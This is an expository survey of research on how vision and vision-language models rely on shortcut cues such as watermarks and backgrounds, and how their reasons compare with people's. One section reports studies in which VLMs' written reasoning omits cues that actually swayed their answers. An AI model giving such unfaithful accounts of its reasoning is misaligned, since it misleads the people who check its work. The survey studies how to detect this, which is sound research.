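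Other benchmarks are much harder to answer without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on 540 images and their questions from 21 public collections. The models answered 40–69% of the questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the models either had no options to choose from or declined to answer. The two studies used different models and questions, so a no-image score describes a particular model on a particular test.

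A model's score without the image also depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse than when they left the image out without saying so. A tester who only asks the model to guess may therefore underestimate how well it can answer from the question's wording alone.

A high score without the picture shows that the model can answer from the text, but it may still use the picture when there is one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that nobody can detect this kind of guessing from the answer alone. It compares answers given with and without the image to label some as suspect, then tests whether the model's internal activity distinguishes suspect answers from the others. A more direct check is to keep the question and change the picture so that the usual answer is wrong. If a model says there is an extractor hood above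 a stove when the photograph shows a shelf there, it is relying on expectation.

A model that scores low without the image may still rely on shortcuts. Leaving out a kitchen photograph removes both the stove and any watermark, so the test cannot detect a shortcut inside the image.

### Searching for cues nobody listed

All the tests so far work best when researchers already suspect a particular shortcut. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) was an early attempt to find possible shortcuts on a large scale. It used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because the units in such networks are easier to interpret. Singla and Feizi ranked the units in the layer before the output by their average contribution to a class, which is the unit's average activity multiplied by its weight for that class. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, workers looked at the pictures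 that most activated the top five units and judged whether each unit responded to the object itself or to something else.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious unit. Singla and Feizi then added visual noise to the regions that activated these units. For drakes, noise in a spurious region lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, compared with less than 5% for noise on the bird. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that the method may miss cues without a definite location, which could include a photograph's overall colour or style.

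A drop in accuracy shows that the model uses the cue, but not that the cue can produce the answer by itself. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) tested for this stronger effect in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They looked for combinations of units that varied within a class, and two people checked the candidates, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes. For each of 100 of these features, they collected 75 real photographs that showed the cue without the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird or graffiti with no freight car. This dataset, *Spurious ImageNet*, uses no masks or pasting, so editing cannot explain the errors.

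Neuhaus and colleagues score a network by the chance that it rates a real picture of the class above a picture with only the spurious cue. A perfect network would score 1. ConvNeXt-L, a modern CNN, scored 0.803 after training on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. It scored 0.910 when first trained on the larger ImageNet collection, which has separate classes for objects such as bird feeders. These scores probably exaggerate the problem in everyday use, because the dataset includes only photographs that fooled at least two of four test networks.

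Counting 322 spurious features doesn't show how many the search missed. To calculate a detection rate, researchers have to know in advance which cues a model relies on, usually by planting them. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 artificial models for this purpose. One gives a bird its full score only if the bird is on a beach. Their agent, SAIA, uses a language model to propose a cue, generates or edits pictures to test it, and writes down a conclusion. It then generates new pictures that should score high or low if the conclusion is right, and starts again if the scores don't match.

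SAIA described the planted cues better than versions of itself that didn't check their own conclusions. In a further test of ten models with two cues each, SAIA found both cues in four of the five models that needed both at once, but in only one of the five where either was enough. Li and colleagues think it probably stopped after finding the first. This is the same stove-or-fridge problem, and it suggests that a tester who finds one shortcut should neutralize it and keep looking.

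The agent also reported that CLIP recognizes teachers by classroom backgrounds and that YOLOv8, an object detector, uses crossings to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues warn that the agent may look for evidence that confirms its language model's existing biases. Every model in the benchmark had a planted cue, so the results don't show how often SAIA would report a shortcut in a model that has none.

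*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested a method for detecting shortcuts by planting five spurious sounds in training data. The classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of these but described the fourth, wind, too vaguely as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms about models that had not learned a shortcut. Four cases are too few to estimate a reliable detection rate, and the method may not work as well on images.

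*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) searches for shortcuts without planting anything or even defining a right answer. Suppose a tester uses CLIP to rank 2,000 kitchen photographs by how well they match "kitchen". A captioning model describes every photograph, and a language model lists the things each caption mentions. If windows appear in 30% of all the captions but 55% of those for CLIP's top matches, the shift is 25 percentage points, and CLIP favours kitchens with windows.

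The captioner will make mistakes, but Parent and colleagues prove that these needn't reverse the result. If it mentions a window in a share $\alpha$ of the pictures that have one and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, the expected shift is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a true shift of 25 points would appear as 17.5 points. The proof assumes that the captioner is equally accurate on the top matches and on the rest. If the captioner detects windows more often in bright, tidy kitchens, and CLIP also ranks those kitchens higher, a shift could appear even if windows themselves don't affect the ranking.

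In a test with photographs of people, 14 of 15 associations kept the same direction in a second collection, so most of them seem to come from the models rather than from one set of pictures. Parent and colleagues also used 16 of the things found to predict which pictures a model would rank in its top 5%, and report an average score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. The score measures how well the list describes the model's rankings, not the share of shortcuts detected. SPELUNKA doesn't distinguish harmful associations from harmless ones, so it can list stoves as well as watermarks.

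Methods that examine learned features also try to make that judgement. Chen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it strongly influences a class but is rarely active in pictures of that class from three large collections. This test picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also recovered the important spurious features that earlier work had reported in seven ImageNet classes. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) discarded patches to find those with an outsized influence, and identified classes where several models relied heavily on something other than the object.

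Recovering known cases is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the method would find unknown ones. Chen and colleagues' rule would also miss a cue that is common in all three collections but rare where people use the model. Fitted cupboards could easily be such a cue.

### What research on people adds

Experiments on human scene recognition can fill some of these gaps by suggesting cues that an automatic search may overlook. A caption is likely to mention a stove but not how far away the back wall is, so a search based on captions would probably miss layout. Someone who has read about the spatial envelope would know to test for it.

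Research on people also supplies statistics about cues. Greene found stoves in 62% of kitchen photographs, so a model that needed a stove to recognize a kitchen would miss more than a third of them. Studies of people have also produced matched pictures that a tester can use as swaps, such as scenes with objects pasted in at a plausible size and textures that keep a scene's rough layout but remove its recognizable objects.

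People can also provide a baseline for the edited pictures. In the two-by-two example, if people with plenty of time named 98% of the objects in all four pasted combinations, hidden or badly cut objects would be unlikely to explain the model's 12-point loss. If people also did worse with toasters in bathrooms, the tester should first check whether those toasters were harder to see.

Whether people use a cue doesn't determine whether a model should. A network might recognize kitchens by a row of power sockets at counter height, which few people would think to mention. The sockets are a valid cue if they predict kitchens as well where the model is used as they did in training. People who rely on fitted cupboards, meanwhile, may misjudge kitchens in a region where few homes have them.

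Adebayo and colleagues let subject experts decide what is spurious. A doctor, for example, can tell that a hospital tag has nothing to do with the age of a child's bones. For kitchens, a tester needs to know how people furnish their homes in the places where the model will be used. The tester can learn this by counting cupboards in photographs from those places, but not by asking students in a laboratory how they recognize a kitchen.

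## Whether a model's reasons match a person's

If a person recognizes a kitchen by its stove and a model recognizes it by an estate agent's watermark, both will answer "kitchen". Researchers can compare four things to find out whether the reasons match. Each gives stronger evidence than the one above it in this table:

| What matches | How to check | How the reasons could still differ |
|---|---|---|
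| Answers | Count how often each is right on the same pictures | Different cues lead to the same label |
| Errors | See whether both fail on the same pictures | A dark picture is hard whichever cue one uses |
| Regions or cues | Compare the parts of the picture that each relies on | Both rely on the stove, one for its shape and the other for its colour |
| Changes in answer | Alter a cue and see whether both change their answers | They may respond differently to cues that nobody has altered |

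Models whose answers match people's are no longer unusual. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), recent models' descriptions scored about as well as the top-ranked human descriptions on two collections of pictures. On one collection, older models' descriptions had scored below even the bottom-ranked human ones.

### The same errors

Two observers who are usually right will agree on most pictures even if they use entirely different cues. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore used a measure called error consistency, which corrects agreement for accuracy. Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

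$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

and error consistency compares this with the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person and a model are each right on 90% of images and agree on 86%. If their errors were unrelated, they would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so error consistency is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. In a set of 100 images, each gets 10 wrong, and they have three of those images in common, compared with the one expected if their errors were unrelated.

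Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret error consistency more concretely in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two observers are equally accurate, it equals the share of responses one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the same agreement. In the example, the model behaves as if it copied 22% of the person's responses.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. Error consistency was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and a ResNet-50. AlexNet, an older network, scored 0.080 with people. CORnet-S, a brain-inspired network, scored 0.066 with people and 0.711 with the ResNet-50, so its errors were much more like the ResNet-50's than like a person's.

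Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann consider shared errors necessary for a shared strategy, but not sufficient. They compare observers who make the same errors to sorting programs that always produce the same list but may work differently. In practice, even two people who use the same cues will make some careless mistakes on different pictures, so the shared-error score between two people is a fairer target for a model than a perfect 1.

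A difference in accuracy also limits the score. If a person is right 95% of the time and a model 75%, they can agree on at most 80% of pictures, so their error consistency can be at most 0.27. If either is always right, the score is zero whatever the other does. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend pictures that observers get right about 75% of the time, and never more than 90%, so ordinary photographs of kitchens would be too easy.

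They also recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer. When they recalculated a well-known comparison of 52 networks with people, people were still clearly more consistent with one another than with the networks, but many of the differences between networks were too small to be reliable. In a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain, a transformer trained like CLIP made the errors most similar to people's, but any of the next several models could have been second.

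An older experiment shows how much correcting for accuracy can matter. In *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?*, Eberhardt, Cader and Serre (2016) showed 204 people greyscale photographs for 50 milliseconds each and gave them half a second to say whether each one contained an animal. People were right 77.4% of the time. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on each layer of three CNNs and used each image's distance from the decision boundary as a measure of the classifier's confidence.

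The classifiers became more accurate with each layer, reaching 97.0% at the last layer of a VGG-16 given extra training on the task. But their match with people peaked at an intermediate layer. At that peak, the correlation between the network's confidence in the right answer and the share of people who got the picture right was 0.383, compared with 0.74 between groups of people. Without the adjustment for correctness, the correlation was 0.829, mostly because the network and people could usually tell animals from other things.

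The later layers may have matched people less well because they contained information that people cannot extract from a glimpse. The network tended to do better than people on camouflaged animals and on objects in unusual surroundings, while people did better on typical pictures, such as a cat facing the camera. People's accuracy rose from 74% to 84% when they had a full second to answer, but Eberhardt and colleagues found no sign that the later layers had become the better match.

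### The same regions

Errors give only indirect evidence about cues. A more direct method is to compare the model's attribution map with the parts of a picture that people mark as important. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) introduced such human importance maps through a game called Clicktionary, in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and a second tries to name the object as early as possible. In a later version, ClickMe, a neural network replaces the second player, which made it practical to collect maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures.

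Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared these maps with those of 84 networks. A network's map showed how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the answer. Two groups of people produced maps that correlated at 0.66, so the team divided each network's correlation with people by 0.66 to express it as a percentage of that level:

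| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Match with human maps |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 63% | 22% |
| DenseNet-121 | Not stated | 38% (the highest) |
| ConvNeXt | 85.8% (the highest) | 22% |

People mostly marked parts of the object, such as an animal's face or a shovel's blade, and marked less of the surroundings than the networks relied on. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, those with higher accuracy matched people less well.

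Even the best match was weak. People tend to mark the middle of a picture, so the team also tested the average of all the human maps, which is the same for every picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people better than this average did.

The low scores may partly reflect how the team made the networks' maps, since such maps can be patchy and hard to interpret. If patchiness were the only problem, blurring the maps should help, but *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that scores still fell as accuracy rose when the maps were 16 times coarser.

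In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found the same decline in a larger collection of networks. They also found that networks got better at predicting the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, and then got worse. Some accurate transformers used cues that people did not, including backgrounds and watermarks. Serre is an author of the animal experiment and of all these map studies that name their authors, so confirmation from other laboratories would be valuable.

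This trend seems to conflict with the finding by Klein and colleagues that a relatively accurate CLIP-trained transformer makes the most human-like errors. But that comparison used distorted pictures, such as sketches, on which the transformer is much more accurate than older networks and therefore closer to people's accuracy, which allows a higher error consistency. A model and a person can also make errors on the same sketches while relying on different parts of them.

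Fel and colleagues showed that training can make the maps more alike. Their "neural harmonizer" adds a penalty to the usual loss for wrong labels. Leaving out a standard term that discourages large weights, the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_i \lVert m_i - h_i \rVert,$$

where $m_i$ and $h_i$ are the most important areas of the model's map and the human map at level of detail *i*, and $\lambda$ sets how much the match matters. The harmonizer raised a vision transformer's match with people from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%. A closer match with people does not have to cost accuracy.

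A higher score after such training is weaker evidence than the same score without it, because the network might learn to produce human-like maps without changing how it decides. That is less likely for the harmonized transformer, because it also became more human-like on a test that the training had not targeted.

In that test, 199 people and the networks judged whether a picture showed an animal when only some of the regions that Clicktionary players had marked were visible. The team measured how quickly accuracy improved as more of these regions appeared. Before it was harmonized, the transformer needed more visible regions than people did to approach its best performance. BagNet-33's improvement most resembled people's, but unlike people, it cannot use the positions of the patches it processes. A close match on this test therefore does not establish a shared strategy.

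Importance maps would also be harder to use for scenes. A player who recognizes a kitchen by its stove can uncover just the stove, but one who recognizes it by the shape of the room would have to uncover most of the picture. The resulting map would look much like one from a player who had used all the objects.

### The same response to a changed cue

Altering a cue reveals differences between people and models that may not show in their accuracy on intact pictures. In *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021) had 14 people and four CNNs sort 576 photographs into animals and vehicles. They removed fine detail from some pictures and coarse shapes from others. In a third group, they kept the overall mix of coarse and fine detail but disturbed where it appeared in the picture.

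The networks did well on intact photographs but needed clearer pictures than people did in all three conditions. The gap was largest when filtering left only fine detail. At one level of this filtering, all four networks disagreed with people on individual pictures more often than their accuracies would predict. People could evidently recognize animals from fine outlines in pictures where the networks could not.

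The team suspected that the networks neglected fine detail because it is much fainter than coarse shapes in ordinary photographs, a difference the human eye compensates for early in processing. When the team strengthened the fine detail in all the pictures and trained the networks on the result, the networks' use of fine detail became more like people's, and the average gap between their thresholds fell from 22.65 to 9.48 standard units. But their use of coarse shapes became less like people's, and that gap grew from 7.81 to 13.87.

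These networks were older, and they were tested on recognizing objects rather than places. Showing people the same edited pictures used in swap tests for shortcuts could provide a similar comparison for scenes. Suppose replacing the stove with a desk lowers a model's accuracy on kitchens by 30 points and people's by 5, while changing the shape of the room lowers people's accuracy more than the model's. The model would then depend more on the stove than people do, and less on the layout, even if both had named every original photograph correctly.

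### Similar representations, different reasons

Many researchers compare how people and networks organize images, rather than their individual decisions. In a common task, people pick the odd one out of three pictures, which shows which two they consider most alike. For a network, researchers compare the patterns of activity the pictures produce.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million human choices about pictures of 1,854 objects and simulated 20 million choices by the network VGG-16. From each set, they derived about 70 dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", that could predict the choices. The similarities between objects for people and those for the network had a correlation of 0.55.

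Despite that correlation, the similarities depended on different properties for people and the network. Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are or what they are for, while the network's more often concerned how things look. One of the network's dimensions resembled the human dimension for animals, but it gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most to each choice, and found that people and the network often made the same choice because of different dimensions.

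A person and a network can judge the same rooms to be similar for different reasons. Suppose they compare two kitchens with stoves and wooden walls, and two bathrooms with white tiles and no stove. The person represents each room only by whether it has a stove, and the network only by whether it has white tiles. Both put the kitchens together, the bathrooms together, and the two pairs far apart, so their similarities match perfectly. If someone then adds a kitchen with a stove and white tiles, the person groups it with the kitchens and the network groups it with the bathrooms.

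The brain comparison by Groen and colleagues gives a similar reason for caution. Their network matched responses in scene-selective cortex well but missed much of the information people used to judge scenes.

The counterargument is that a network that organizes images as people do should also generalize as people do. Suppose a network learns the label "animal" from a single photograph of a lizard. If it represents lizards as similar to plants because of their colour, texture or background, it may apply the label to plants. If it represents lizards as similar to other animals, it is more likely to apply the label to dogs and birds, as a person would.

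Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tested whether this helps in practice. They adjusted one model to predict human odd-one-out choices, used it to generate a much larger set of human-like choices about ImageNet pictures, and trained other models to reproduce those choices. Lampinen and Greff (2025), who announced the work's publication in *Nature* in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, gave an example of the problem. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because of superficial features such as background colour and texture.

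On choices between broadly different kinds of thing, the original models agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After training, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time, more than the 62% agreement between people. Models can exceed that figure because a majority choice is less erratic than an individual's.

The training also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 tests in which models learned categories from one example of each. These tests used ten image datasets, including Places365. Accuracy rose when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and it rose by up to 9.5 points on photographs that people find easy but models often get wrong.

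These improvements are good evidence that human-like organization is useful, but weaker evidence that the models came to use human cues, because the training rewarded human-like choices regardless of which cues produced them. A model could group animals partly by their natural backgrounds and still do better on most of these tests. The one-example tests also measured whether models were right, not whether they wrongly applied a label to the same pictures as people would.

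### Stated reasons

Vision-language models (VLMs) that write answers can also explain them. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually influenced the answer. For example, a model might label a picture a kitchen because of a watermark, but give the reason "there is a stove." That explanation is unfaithful, even if the picture does show a stove and a person might give the same reason.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested whether VLMs mention a cue that changes their answer. They used 100 questions about which of two marked objects was closer to the camera. They made two versions of each question, one with an irrelevant cue favouring the right answer and one with an irrelevant cue favouring the wrong answer. The cues were either in the text, such as a hint or asterisks beside an option, or in the picture, such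 as a thicker box around one object.

For cases where a model was right when the cue helped and wrong when it misled, GPT-4.1 classified the model's written reasoning by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned it but set it aside, or left it out. Reliance on the cue almost never appeared in the reasoning of ordinary VLMs or of those that had learned to reason by imitating examples. It appeared much more often in the reasoning of models trained with rewards for correct answers, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. But even the reasoning of these models mentioned cues in the picture less often than cues in the text, and hardly ever mentioned the thickness of the box.

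On the Waterbirds photographs, all the models often cited the surroundings as a reason for their identification of the bird. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which more women than men are blond, no model cited gender as a reason for its judgement of hair colour, although many mentioned the person's gender. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models cite a cue when it seems reasonable to use. If so, a VLM would readily mention a stove but might leave out a watermark, the kind of cue a tester most needs to know about.

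The photographs provide less direct evidence than the edited questions. The helpful and misleading groups contained different pictures, so comparing them cannot show that water changed the answer for a particular bird. GPT-4.1 may also have misread some explanations, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study. Some unfaithful explanations had a warning sign, in that the model reasoned towards the right answer and then abruptly gave the other one. This happened less often with cues in the picture.

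Two works from 2026 propose tests that edit the picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts two methods from text models. The first changes something in the picture and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether its explanation mentions the edit. The second takes account of how much the model's probabilities change, even if its final answer stays the same.

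Suppose removing the stove lowers a model's probability for "kitchen" by 40 percentage points, removing the fridge lowers it by 20, removing the tiles by 5 and removing a calendar by 1. If the explanation mentions the stove and the fridge, the correlation between being mentioned and having an effect is 0.88. If the explanation mentions the stove and the tiles, the correlation is only 0.39, even though the explanation still includes the most important object.

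*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) instead edits the things cited in a model's explanation and checks whether the new answer and explanation are consistent with the old ones. The answer need not change if enough other evidence remains, such as a fridge in a kitchen whose stove was removed. This test can expose a cited cue that had no influence, but it would not find a watermark that the explanation left out, so a tester would need both approaches.

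### Whether people know their own cues

People's explanations may be unreliable too. Someone who says they recognized a kitchen by its stove may have noticed the stove only after recognizing the room. Several experiments on scene recognition show that people can use information without being able to report it. Viewers of hybrid images noticed only one of the two scenes, but both could affect what they recognized next. The textures that Brady and colleagues made helped people identify objects, even though nobody could reliably name the scenes.

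Human importance maps are also a kind of report, because players mark what they believe is important. According to *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, these maps were at best weakly related to maps of what attracts people's attention. The players could still be right, since people may look at things that don't help them name the object. Linsley and colleagues report that the marked regions were more useful for recognizing objects than regions that merely stood out. People therefore know something about which parts of a picture are enough to recognize an object, but this doesn't show that they normally rely on those parts.

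A fair comparison would test people's explanations and the model's in the same way. An experimenter could ask people and a VLM why each picture shows a kitchen, remove what they named, and see how often their answers change. The experimenter would also have to remove things they didn't name, to find cues the explanations left out. If people's explanations failed these tests as often as the model's, a mismatch between the explanations would be weak evidence that people and the model actually had different reasons.

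### When a mismatch matters

Relying on a valid cue that people ignore, such as the power sockets in a kitchen, is not in itself a flaw in a model. Linsley and colleagues accept that networks' unfamiliar strategies may be valuable for tasks such as analysing medical images, where people's visual habits may not be the best guide.

A mismatch matters more when someone has to predict the model's mistakes. A person who assumes that a model recognizes kitchens by their stoves will trust it in any room with a clearly visible stove, and won't expect its errors if it actually relies on the tiles. An accurate description of the model's cues could solve this even if those cues differ from a person's, but an inaccurate one would make it worse. A mismatch also matters to scientists who use a network as a theory of human vision, because a network that gets the right answers in a different way does not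 explain how people recognize scenes.

When a person checks a model's work, it can help if the two make different errors. Suppose both are right 90% of the time, and the person labels 1,000 images independently, then reviews only those on which the two disagree. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 10 images, and the review will miss at most those. With an error consistency of 0.22, both will be wrong on about 30. If they make all the same errors, both will be wrong on 100, and the review will catch none of them.
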